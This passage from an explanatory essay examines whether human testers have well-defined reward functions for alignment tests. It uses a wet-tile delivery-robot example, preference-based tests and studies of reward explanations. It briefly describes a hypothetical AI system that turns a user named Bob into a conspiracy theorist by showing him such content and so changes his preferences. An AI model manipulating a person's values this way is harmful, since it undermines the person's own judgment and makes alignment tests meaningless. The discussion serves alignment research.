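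Armstrong proposes constructing a reward function from the partial preferences. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, covers his research agenda, which leaves most of this work to the AI system. The system would group similar preferences, extend each one to situations it didn't originally cover, and add them up, weighted by strength. People's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower those weights. Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) because it is stable and easy to transfer between agents. He doesn't claim that human preferences already have that form.

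If Armstrong is right, a tester's reward function depends partly on how somebody constructs it. Two careful people might start with the same tester's partial preferences and arrive at wet-tile costs of 3 and 5, and neither would be wrong, because the tester had no exact cost beforehand. Armstrong hopes that such differences won't matter much, provided every version avoids disasters. But they can reverse the result of an exact test. In the wet-tile building the boundary is at 4, so costs of 3 and 5 give opposite answers.

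Armstrong accepts that the assumption is harmless in many circumstances, and Brown and colleagues can fairly reply that the known reward function is an idealization, which they later relax. They add that a test based on actions or preferences only requires that a linear combination of features can approximate the tester's reward function, but this still assumes that the tester has a reward function to approximate.

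A narrow task may also need only a few settled comparisons. Two were enough on the island, and a tester with no opinion on many other questions could still mark both answers correctly. This works when the tester has already settled the comparisons that the test needs. In the wet-tile building, the tester has to compare one wet tile with four extra dry ones, and a person who knows only that wet tiles are worse than dry ones can't do that.

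### Options that a person cannot rank

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions preferences must meet for a single utility function to summarize them. Their theorem, now usually stated with four axioms, concerns preferences between lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
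- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same.

Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The theorem gives a number to each whole outcome, such as a route. Brown and colleagues also need that number to be a sum of rewards for the separate tiles, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

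When a person can't rank two options, their preferences violate the completeness axiom. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either leave to fight the Nazis or stay to look after his mother. The student finds neither option better, but he doesn't find them equally good either. Philosophers distinguish these two cases with the small-improvement test, in which they make one option slightly better and ask again. If the student had found the options equally good, he would prefer to fight after learning that he could contribute a little more to the war. If he still has no preference, he didn't find them equally good.

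The test also works on the delivery robot's two routes. Suppose a tester can't rank the short route, with its one wet tile, against the long dry one. If they found the routes equally good, their penalty for a wet tile would be exactly 4. Now suppose a door opens that takes one dry tile off the short route. With a wet-tile penalty of 4, the short route's total penalty is 7 and the long route's is 8, so the tester should prefer the short one. If they still can't choose, their wet-tile penalty isn't 4. It can't be any other single number either, because then they would have preferred one of the original routes.

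Wang points out that a single reward function presupposes completeness, so no such function can represent this tester. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Even a wet tile can raise this problem, because a robot that drives through water might leave a trail for somebody to slip on, and the tester must then choose between safety and speed. Trivial choices can also be hard. One of Wang's examples is the choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where it seems fine to pick arbitrarily. A tester who cares as little about the choice between the two routes could let both robots pass.

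Some philosophers reply that hard choices are only a matter of uncertainty, which Wang describes as a minority position. On this view, the tester assigns an exact value to a wet tile but hasn't yet worked it out. The answer key is incomplete either way, but an uncertain tester can find the missing value by thinking harder or trying the routes, while a tester with a real gap in their preferences has no value to find. Wang argues that people can still resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and so form a preference they didn't have, without learning any new facts. If a tester does this during the test, their answer is a new decision, and there is no earlier value to check it against.

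Preference queries can hide such gaps because they force a choice. Someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different days. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a learning system will then model a fully rational person as less than rational. Their main example is language-model training, where people have to pick one of two answers and can't mark them as incomparable. The same would happen with a tester who picks each route about half the time. Software that assumes one true penalty and some random error would estimate the penalty at about 4 and treat the variation as carelessness. It would then predict that the tester will mostly choose the short route once it is a tile shorter, but the tester might keep wavering as before.

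Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should give up completeness and allow for several utility functions. They also want designers to give up continuity in some cases. If a robot must always obey an instruction to shut down, no amount of success at its task should compensate for disobeying, and no finite penalty can guarantee this when the task can be arbitrarily valuable. This hardly matters in a small test like the island's, where a large enough finite penalty has the same effect.

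### Checking a robot against a range of weights

A tester with several acceptable weights can test the robot against all of them. The robot passes if it acts well by every acceptable weight and fails if it acts badly by every one. If it acts well by some and badly by others, the test is inconclusive.

Suppose a tester is sure that the penalty for a wet tile is somewhere from 3 to 6 but can't narrow it down further. At the start of the building, driving through is right if the penalty is below 4, and going around is right if it is above 4. The tester therefore can't pass or fail a robot on this choice, whichever route it takes. Asking the robot more questions doesn't help, because the tester already knows what it will do.

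The same range does settle some other choices, as long as the boundary lies outside it.

| Choice | Going around is better if a wet tile costs more than | Right answer for costs from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the building | 4 | Open |
| On the tile just before the puddle | 8 | Drive through |
| At the start of another building, where the dry route is only two tiles longer | 2 | Go around |

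A robot with a wet-tile penalty of 10 turns back when someone sets it down just before the puddle. Turning back is a mistake under every penalty from 3 to 6, and it loses at least 2 units of reward. The tester can therefore reject this robot without having one definite reward function.

Tolerating a small loss can settle some of the open cases. At the start of the building, a robot that goes around loses at most 1, if the cost is 3, and a robot that drives through loses up to 2, if the cost is 6. If the tester accepts a loss of 1 on this choice, the robot that goes around passes because its loss is acceptable for every cost in the range. The verdict on the other robot stays open because driving through is acceptable only for costs up to 5. In the earlier example of a tester who wrote 3.9 instead of 3, a tolerance let a bad robot pass because the test calculated the loss from one wrong number.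 Calculating the largest loss over a range avoids this error if the range includes every cost the tester would accept.

But the tester still has to know where the range ends, and someone who is unsure of the penalty may be just as unsure of its limits. If the lower limit is 4.1 instead of 3, going around is the right answer for every penalty in the range, and the verdict is settled. The method needs less precise knowledge only when the ends of the range are well away from a boundary.

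### Behaviour that fits opposite rewards

When a tester's values are implicit, software has to infer the reward function from what the tester does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine it. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

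Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a decision rule p always picks the best option, −p always picks the worst. Suppose a person walks the long way around a puddle. They might assign −1 to each tile and a further −10 to a wet one, score the direct route at −14 and the long way at −8, and choose the higher score. Or they might assign the same numbers with positive signs, score the routes at 14 and 8, and always choose the lower score. These two people would make the same choices in every building, and so would a third who has no preferences and follows a fixed set of habits.

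Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so the explanations with R and −R are about equally simple. The explanation with fixed habits and no preferences is among the simplest, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the explanation people would find reasonable to be longer, since it has to record how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. They present this last claim as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition.

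More observations wouldn't help, because the observer in this argument already knows the person's complete policy. Testing a person in several environments can narrow down their reward function if they are known to act optimally, but here the planner is unknown too. An observer with no assumptions about the planner can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy the observer then follows on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

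Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and ask whether an observer could find it, so none of this proves that people lack one. But their result weakens the obvious argument that a tester's choices show they have a reward function, because the same choices also fit somebody with no preferences.

In practice, nobody would conclude that a person who avoids puddles secretly loves them. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose building a minimal set of these assumptions into the software. This seems enough to rule out −R, especially if the tester also says they dislike puddles and the software can assume they mean it.

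A smaller disagreement about the planner is harder to dismiss. Suppose again that a person goes around the puddle. They might choose rationally with a wet-tile penalty of 6, or their penalty might be 3 but they overreact to visible hazards and choose as if it were doubled. Either way, they act on a penalty of 6 in every building, so observing more of their choices can't show which explanation is right. Yet a robot should go around the puddle in the first case and drive through it in the second. Whoever builds the test has to decide whether the overreaction is a bias to correct or part of what the person values. Under the usual assumption, that people choose well apart from random errors, it counts as part of what the person values.

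### Which reward function counts after a change

A tester might have a definite reward function on the day of the test and a different one a month later, partly because of the robot's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the person a cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have.

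In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who initially rates this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each showing at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it to show them at every step. Whether a system that always shows them passes an alignment test therefore depends on which Bob's judgment counts.

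| Whose judgment counts | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | Fails |
| Bob as he is at the end | Passes |
| Bob at each moment, over three or more steps | Passes |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | Fails |

Brown and colleagues' tester supplies their values once, so by default the test uses their initial reward function. One advantage is that a robot can't pass by changing the tester's values. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he writes the test, a system can pass only by keeping him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it and rate every step at −10. Judged by his initial reward function, the right system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

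*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, whose actions may also shape people's values. On that view, a robot should be retested over time. But a later test would use the reward function that the robot helped to produce, so the converted Bob would pass the system that converted him.

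Whether the later function should count depends on why it changed. For example, a tester's wet-tile cost might fall from 6 to 3 after a month of watching a robot drive through puddles. They may have learned that its wheels leave no trail, in which case most people would accept the new number. Or they may have got used to dirty floors, which is a less convincing reason to accept it, even though the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob's case, where the influence can seem desirable under a different story with the same mathematics. They also assume that all the reward functions and how they change are known, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing information.

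The tester can decide that the reward function they have on a certain date is the one that counts, much as Armstrong's agenda aims to construct a person's preferences at one moment. That makes the test well defined, but the tester has to choose which version of the person has authority, and they can't derive that choice from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of making this choice and found that each either encourages influence the person might not want or is too cautious to be useful.

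Their most cautious proposal uses every reward function at once. A policy qualifies if each version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system, and if no other qualifying policy is better for one version without being worse for another. They designed this standard for choosing what a system should do, but a tester could also apply it to a finished robot. Suppose the tester whose wet-tile penalty fell from 6 to 3 would, without a robot, do the delivery themselves at a penalty of 9. A robot that goes around incurs a penalty of 8 under both functions, so it qualifies. A robot that drives through incurs 7 under the later function but 10 under the earlier one, so it doesn't. If the tester could do the delivery at a penalty of 7.5, neither robot would qualify, and by this standard both should be left switched off.

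Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of which preferences count. They chose simple examples to prove that each standard can fail, and they say the next step is to study realistic settings with data from real people. A month with a delivery robot might move a tester's wet-tile cost from 6 to 5, which changes nothing at the start of the building, or from 6 to 3, which reverses the right answer, and only observing testers can show which is more common.

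## Simulation and a pilot study: a test built from the tester's choices

Few people could put a number on the penalty for a wet tile, but almost anyone can choose between two routes. Brown and colleagues use such choices to build a test for people whose values are implicit. The tester never writes down a weight or reads the robot's weights, so the test does not need two of the assumption's four claims. It still requires that the tester have a reward function and that their choices reflect it.

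### From choices to a test

The procedure has six steps.

1. Show the tester pairs of trajectories and record which one they prefer in each pair.
2. Use the answers to estimate a probability distribution over the tester's weights. Weights that explain the answers well get a high probability.
3. Turn each answer into an inequality. If the tester prefers A to B, the weights w must satisfy w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0, where φ(A) is the total of each feature along trajectory A.
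4. Drop the questions that are nearly tied, meaning that the two trajectories probably differ by less than ε in reward.
5. Drop any inequality that follows from the others.
6. Put the remaining questions to the robot, which passes if it makes the same choice as the tester every time.

Suppose each question offers the delivery robot's tester a route with one wet tile and a dry route that is some number of tiles longer. The reward falls by 1 for each tile and by a further c for a wet tile. Accepting a detour of 8 extra tiles indicates that c is greater than 8, and refusing a detour of 12 indicates that c is less than 12. Suppose the tester's true c is 10, though the tester doesn't know this and the software isn't given it. The tester answers five questions. Under the model of random errors described below, the most probable value of c given these answers is about 10.9, and ε is 1.

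| Extra tiles on the dry route | Tester's choice | Inequality | Estimated difference in reward | Used in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dry | c > 4 | 6.9 | No, follows from c > 8 |
| 8 | Dry | c > 8 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 10 | Dry | c > 10 | 0.9 | No, nearly tied |
| 12 | Wet | c < 12 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 13 | Wet | c < 13 | 2.1 | No, follows from c < 12 |

The robot has to answer two questions, and it passes if its own c is between 8 and 12. Dropping the nearly tied question makes sense here because the tester values those two routes equally and could have picked either. If it had stayed in, a robot with a c of 9.9 would have failed for choosing a route the tester likes just as much.

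The order of the last two filters matters. If the software had removed redundant inequalities first, it would have dropped c > 8 because c > 10 implies it. It would then have dropped c > 10 as nearly tied, leaving only c < 12, and a robot whose reward function doesn't penalize water at all would have passed.

The range from 8 to 12 replaces the aligned reward polytope but covers a different region. In the wet-tile building, every robot with a c above 8 behaves as this tester wants. A robot with a c of 15 is therefore aligned there, but it fails the test because it would accept a detour of 12 extra tiles, which the building never requires. A test built from the polytope avoids questions about such detours, but constructing the polytope requires the reward function, which this tester can't supply.

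### Driving tests with a simulated tester

Brown and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated driving. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a tester can't check every situation, as they could in a small gridworld. The tester was a program that used its own reward function to choose which trajectories it preferred.

The best tests classified every robot correctly. Accuracy improved little after the tester had answered about 50 preference queries, and one perfect test had only six questions. At half a minute per query, a human tester could answer 50 in 25 minutes, and the resulting test would work for any number of robots. The method would be practical if people answered as the program did.

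The 100% figure means that a short test gave the same verdicts as a much longer test made of the same kind of question. Brown and colleagues started with a pool of more than 1,000 preference questions and set aside those that were too close at the chosen ε. They labelled a simulated robot as aligned if it agreed with the tester's true reward function on all the rest, so the figure doesn't measure how well the robots drove.

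This is good evidence that the short test loses little information, but weaker evidence about how a robot would drive. If the pool included questions about inferior routes, a robot that always takes the best route could still count as misaligned, and the short test would count as correct for failing that robot.

In a 2020 workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues concluded from their gridworld and driving results that highly efficient and accurate tests are possible. That conclusion is reasonable for testers like the simulated one. Panigrahi and Patnaik also found high accuracy when they reproduced the gridworld part of the work, but this doesn't independently confirm the driving results.

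The simulation results cannot support the assumption that a human tester has a reward function, because the programmers gave the simulated tester one. They also gave it the same features as the robots and made its choices depend on its rewards. The result would have been 100% whether or not any human has a reward function. A poor result would have been just as uninformative about people, because it would have been evidence of a fault in the procedure.

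Programmers could make the simulated tester less ideal, for instance by letting its wet-tile cost drift from 6 to 3 during the questions. The simulation would then show how much such a drift reduces accuracy, but it couldn't show whether people's costs drift, because the programmers would have chosen the drift themselves.

### The pilot with human answers

Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot in which people answered the preference queries. The best test classified 72% of the robots correctly. This is their only driving result that doesn't start from a programmer-written reward function, so it bears most directly on the assumption, but it is hard to interpret.

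| Detail of the pilot | What Brown and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Who answered | The researchers themselves |
| Number of people | Not reported |
| Number of questions | Not reported |
| Number of robots tested | Not reported |
| How they decided which robots were aligned | By eye |
| Accuracy | 72% at the best value of ε |
| Accuracy from guessing | Not reported, but about 50% if the set was balanced as intended |

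The number of robots matters a great deal. If there were 25, then 72% means 18 correct verdicts, and somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about 2% of the time. If there were 100, a coin would almost never manage it. The 72% is also the highest figure across several values of ε, which gives chance more opportunities. With 25 robots and ten values of ε, the best of ten sets of coin tosses would reach 72% about a fifth of the time. (That treats the ten results as independent. In practice they would overlap, since they come from the same answers and the same robots, so the true chance would be lower.)

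Accuracy should peak at some middle value of ε. When ε is very small, the test keeps nearly every question, including those where the tester's answer was close to a coin toss, and a few wrong answers can make every robot fail. When ε is very large, the software drops every question and every robot passes. Both extremes score 50% on a balanced set. But choosing ε by the final accuracy requires knowing which robots are aligned, which a real tester doesn't know.

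The simulation and the pilot used different standards of alignment as well as different testers, so the fall from 100% to 72% can't be attributed to the human tester alone. In the simulation, a robot had to agree with a known reward function on a large pool of questions to count as aligned. In the pilot, the researchers judged alignment by eye, and their judgment can also be wrong.

If the test gave the right verdict on every robot but the judgment by eye was right only 72% of the time, the reported accuracy would be 72%. It would also be 72% if the judgments were perfect and the test was right 72% of the time, or if each was right about 83% of the time and their errors were independent. In the last case, they agree when both are right (0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69) or both are wrong (0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.03), for a total of 0.72. The pilot's results can't be used to tell which of these happened.

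Even if all the errors came from the test, they could have several causes. The researchers' choices might not have reflected what they wanted, or they might have cared about something that the features left out, such as how sharply the car brakes. They might also have answered too few questions. Only in the first case would they have failed to choose by their own reward function. The researchers also knew how the test worked and what it measured, so people without that knowledge might well do worse.

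The pilot is therefore weak evidence that human choices can carry some information about which robots a person would approve of. It doesn't show that those choices come from a single reward function, and 72% would be too low to approve a car.

### Answers that no reward function can satisfy

A human tester can give answers that contradict each other, which a simulated tester with a fixed reward function and no random errors can't do. Suppose three routes lead to the door. Route A is short but wet, route B is long and dry, and route C is medium length and dry but passes through a crowded lobby. The tester prefers A to B because it is quicker, B to C because it avoids the crowd, and C to A because it stays dry. These preferences form a cycle, even though each seems sensible on its own.

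The procedure turns these answers into three inequalities:

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

w · (φ(B) − φ(C)) > 0

w · (φ(C) − φ(A)) > 0

If we add the left-hand sides, every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero. Three positive numbers can't add up to zero, so no weights satisfy all three inequalities.

Adding more features wouldn't help, because they would cancel in the same way. A more complicated reward function wouldn't help either, because no function can give A a higher total than B, B a higher total than C, and C a higher total than A. If all three questions stay in the test, every robot that chooses by a reward function fails, including the one the tester would have liked best. A robot could pass only by choosing in some other way, such as by repeating a stored list of the tester's answers.

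A tester's answers can contradict each other without forming a cycle of three routes. Suppose a tester accepts a dry detour of 9 extra tiles to avoid a wet tile but, on another question, refuses a detour of 8. If every tile carries a penalty p and a wet tile carries an additional penalty c, these answers require c > 9p and c < 8p. Both can hold only if p is negative, which means the robot gains reward from each tile. For example, a robot with weights of +1 for every tile and +8.5 for a wet one passes both questions, because it prefers 9 extra tiles to a wet tile, and a wet tile to 8 extra tiles. Such a robot would wander around the building for as long as it could. Adding a question about whether the robot would rather arrive than wander excludes this robot, and then no robot with a reward function can pass.

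Contradictory answers at least give the software a sign that something is wrong, but many mistakes produce no contradiction. If the tester with a true c of 10 mistakenly refuses the 9-tile detour but answers everything else correctly, the answers are consistent and put c between 8 and 9. The test looks normal, but a robot with the tester's exact weights fails it.

### The Bradley-Terry model of mistakes

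Since people's choices are sometimes inconsistent or mistaken, software for learning from preferences usually allows for errors. The standard way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

R(A) and R(B) are the person's total rewards for the two trajectories, and β is their sensitivity to the difference. When the rewards are equal, the person picks each trajectory with probability 50%. As the difference grows, the probability of picking the better one rises, and it rises faster with a higher β. The probabilities below assume β = 1 and independent errors.

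| Difference in reward | One answer is correct | Ten answers are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

The last column matters because a robot has to match the tester on every question. Even a robot that has exactly the tester's weights and never makes an error fails if the tester answered any question wrong. On a test of ten questions that each have a reward difference of 1, this happens about 96% of the time. If the differences are 5, it happens only about 6% of the time. Dropping close questions therefore helps a lot. So does keeping the test short, since the tester answers six questions with a difference of 1 all correctly 15% of the time, compared with 4% for ten.

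The model also solves the problem of contradictory answers, in a sense. One cycle rules out all possible weights under the strict inequalities, but Bradley-Terry gives every answer some probability, so the software can always find the weights that make the answers most likely. For the cycle of A, B and C, with no other evidence, those weights make the three routes equally good. Each answer then has a probability of one half, and the whole cycle one in eight. The estimated differences are all zero, so the software drops the three questions as ties, and robots can pass again.

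This is the right outcome if the tester really is indifferent between the routes. But a tester might care a great deal about speed, crowds and water, with each comparison drawing their attention to a different one. The software then treats strong but conflicting preferences as indifference, and the test leaves out choices that matter to this tester.

### Estimating which questions are close

The software has to estimate which questions are close using the same answers that may contain the mistakes. Suppose the tester's true c is 5, and they answer questions about detours of 4, 6 and 8 extra tiles, with β = 1 and ε = 1. They correctly accept the detour of 4 and refuse the detour of 8, but wrongly accept the detour of 6. That mistake has a 27% chance of happening because the true difference in reward is only 1.

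The value of c that makes these three answers most likely is about 7.1. The software then estimates the differences like this:

| Extra tiles | Tester's answer | True difference | Estimated difference | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accepts, correctly | 1 | 3.1 | Dropped because it follows from c > 6 |
| 6 | Accepts, wrongly | 1 | 1.1 | Kept |
| 8 | Refuses, correctly | 3 | 0.9 | Dropped as nearly tied |

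The filter has kept the wrong answer and removed the most reliable correct one. The test's one remaining question requires a robot to accept a detour of 6 extra tiles. A robot with the tester's true c of 5 fails, while one with a c of 50 passes.

More questions would usually correct this. If the tester answered the 6-tile question three times and the software took the majority, the answer would be right 82% of the time instead of 73%, and further repetition would keep improving it. Repetition only works if the errors are independent. A tester who always overrates the danger of a puddle will give the same wrong answer each time, and the software will assign that answer a higher probability of being right.

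The size of a reward difference also has no meaning apart from β, the person's sensitivity to reward. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone can't show whether somebody who answers inconsistently cares little about the difference or cares a lot and is careless. This affects ε, which is supposed to be the loss that the tester will tolerate. If β is set to half its true value, the software will estimate every difference at about twice its true size and keep questions that it should have dropped.

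The Bradley-Terry model adds random error to a reward function but still assumes that the function exists and stays fixed. R(A) is the same whether the person compares A with B or with C, and the same on the first question as on the fiftieth. An experiment could check one consequence of this. If a person prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each difference in reward is 1 when β is 1. The difference between A and C must then be 2, so the person should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

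Suppose instead that they prefer C to A 73% of the time. No reward function and no value of β can produce all three percentages, and the closest fit is again that the routes are equally good, with 50% for each choice. After one round of questions, this person might look like an indifferent tester who was guessing. After 100 rounds, the model would predict about 50 choices each way on each question, but the tester's choices would have split about 73 to 27, which is too large a difference to be chance. Detecting such a tester requires asking the same questions many times, and the six steps of the procedure don't include this check.

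## Experiments on reading a robot's reward function

Software can compare a tester's reward function with the robot's if the tester can write theirs down, so that tester doesn't need to read the robot's. Reading matters more for a tester who can't write the function down but expects to recognize a wrong one. For example, an operator might see on a settings screen that the robot's reward for a wet tile is −2. The operator has to work out how a robot with that reward would behave, then decide whether they want that behavior. Most of the experimental evidence concerns only the first step.

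### Kinds of explanation and measures of understanding

Sanneman and Shah designed an experiment on this first step in 2021. They were interested in teaching robots, since someone who can see where a robot has misunderstood their goals can correct it more quickly. Their design compares many kinds of reward explanation, meaning any display or description intended to tell a person what a robot's reward function is. Some explanations describe the function's features and weights, while others show the behaviour it produces. An explanation can also be an abstraction, which groups related features under one heading so that there is less to read.

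For a delivery robot with weights of −1 for every tile and a further −2 for a wet one, the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind of explanation | What the tester sees | What the tester still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Features and weights | Tile −1, wet tile −2 | Which route these numbers favour |
| Abstraction | Floor hazards count for more than distance | Which hazards, and how much more |
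| Behaviour | A recording of the robot driving through the puddle | Why it did that, and what it would do elsewhere |

Sanneman and Shah measure understanding with two tasks about features and two about behaviour, because each kind of explanation leaves different work to the reader. With only the feature tasks, a list of weights would have looked like the best explanation almost by definition, since participants could copy their answers from it.

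They also describe four ways in which a setting can be more or less complex. One is the number of features, which should matter because a reader has one pair of weights to compare with two features, 15 pairs with six, and 45 with ten. More features also make behaviour harder to predict, because the reader has more terms to add up for each route. Even a five-by-five grid has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners, and the best route may be a longer one.

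### More features, more work

Sanneman and Shah then ran experiments with human participants, published as *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When reward functions had more features, participants had a higher workload and understood the functions less well. Giving people the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex functions, but participants given full or nearly full information also had a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. In the complex settings, participants given abstractions also had a lower workload and gave more favourable ratings.

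These results give some support to the claim that a tester can read a robot's reward function. People learn more from the numbers than from watching behaviour alone. The support is weakest for robots with many features, whose behaviour is also the hardest to check in other ways.

Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), describes a longer series of experiments. Sanneman varied the number of features, the number of tasks participants did at once, and the number of robots or other agents sharing the work. Together, the results suggested the same trade-off, in which direct and complete information helps people but increases their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise if they suited the domain, the situation and the person using them.

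Participants also gave more favourable ratings to settings with more agents. Sanneman suggests that several simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few complicated ones. But people can rate an explanation favourably without being able to predict anything from it.

A tester should be more cautious about abstractions than a teacher. In the wet-tile building, a tester with a wet-tile penalty of 10 wants a robot that turns back when somebody sets it down just before the puddle. A robot does this only if its own penalty is above 8. The heading "strongly avoids wet floors" would fairly describe both a robot with a penalty of 6, which drives through, and one with a penalty of 10, which turns back. A teacher can learn from this heading that the robot has roughly the right idea, but a tester needs to know whether the penalty is above 8, which the heading leaves out.

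### Judging the weights and judging the behaviour

Sanneman also proposed four metrics for reward alignment, which is how closely a person's reward function matches a robot's, and tested them on human participants. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, found two components: feature alignment (how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting behaviour is).

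Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one metric of each type to measure how well people understood an explanation. The feature metric is called feature ranking. Participants rank the features by importance, and the researchers break the ranking into pairs. If H is the set of pairs from the participant's ranking and G is the set from the true one, the score is

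FR = (number of pairs in both H and G) / (number of pairs in either H or G).

Suppose a robot penalizes wet tiles most, then carpet, then distance. A participant who ranks carpet first, wet tiles second and distance third orders two of the three pairs correctly. The two rankings contain four different ordered pairs in total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Someone who ranked the three features at random would average 0.4, so middling scores on a short list aren't evidence of much understanding.

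The policy metric is called best demonstration. Participants show the best way to do a task according to the function they have just read, and the researchers score this trajectory with the robot's true function R:

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(participant's)) / (R(best) − R(worst)).

A perfect demonstration scores 1, and the worst possible trajectory scores 0.

A tester can do well on one metric and badly on the other. In the earlier example, a tester could read the robot's weights of −1 and −2 and correctly rank water as more important than distance, but wrongly conclude that the robot will go around the puddle. The robot drives through it because the short route scores −6 and the long one −8. A tester who wants a robot that stays dry would therefore approve this one by mistake.

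This tester could also get a high score for best demonstration. Suppose the worst trip possible in the time allowed has a reward of −26, which is 20 worse than the best. The tester demonstrates the long route, which is 2 worse than the best, so the score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If the short and long routes were the only possible trips, the same demonstration would score 0. The metric depends on how bad the worst option is, so a score near 1 doesn't show that someone predicted the one decision they cared about.

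The opposite mistake is to predict the behaviour correctly and get the features wrong. Suppose a robot's weights are −1 for every tile, an additional −3 for carpet and an additional −10 for water, and the tester watches it in a building with no carpet. They could predict every route correctly while believing that the robot's reward function penalises carpet more than water, or doesn't include carpet at all. The mistake has no effect until somebody moves the robot to a building with a carpeted corridor. Crossing five carpeted tiles gives this robot a reward of −20, so it would travel 19 bare tiles to avoid them.

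Verification depends on policy alignment, but the policy measures seem to be the less dependable of the two. Sanneman and colleagues report that these measures had weaker loadings in the earlier factor analysis, meaning they followed their component less closely. The researchers think this is probably because people have to work out the best policy from the reward function before they can answer, which is difficult.

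### How much detail an explanation keeps

Sanneman and colleagues then studied how an abstraction's level of detail affects its readers. They used the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for compressing information while keeping whatever helps to predict some other quantity. Here the software compresses a reward function's features, X, into a smaller number of groups, Z, which should still predict the reward, Y. It chooses the groups to maximize

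I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

The first term measures how much information the groups preserve about the reward. The second measures the abstraction's complexity, which is how much information the groups preserve about the original features. A higher β produces a simpler explanation with fewer groups.

The researchers also calculated each explanation's distortion, the average squared error in predicting the reward from the groups. Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1. If an explanation puts the two good squares in one group and the two bad ones in another, and shows each group's average, the distortion is 0.025. If it groups the best square with the worst and the middle two together, the distortion is 0.745. Both explanations have the same complexity because each has two groups of two, but the second is almost useless for predicting the reward.

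Sanneman and colleagues expected higher distortion to go with poorer understanding, and higher complexity with more workload. They tested this in two online surveys. In the first, participants found a path across a five-by-five grid where each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square in one grid and were random in the other. In the second survey, participants planned a route to collect coloured samples, and the reward depended on how blue each sample was, either continuously or in sudden jumps.

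The explanations were heat maps that divided the squares or colours into between one and eight regions. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the researchers based some maps on irrelevant quantities. For example, they divided a grid into vertical strips when the rewards had no such pattern. Each participant saw two explanations, one for each reward function, and completed the two understanding tasks and a standard workload questionnaire after each explanation. Each survey had 45 participants after exclusions, which were mostly for failed attention checks or unanswered questions.

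The table gives the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

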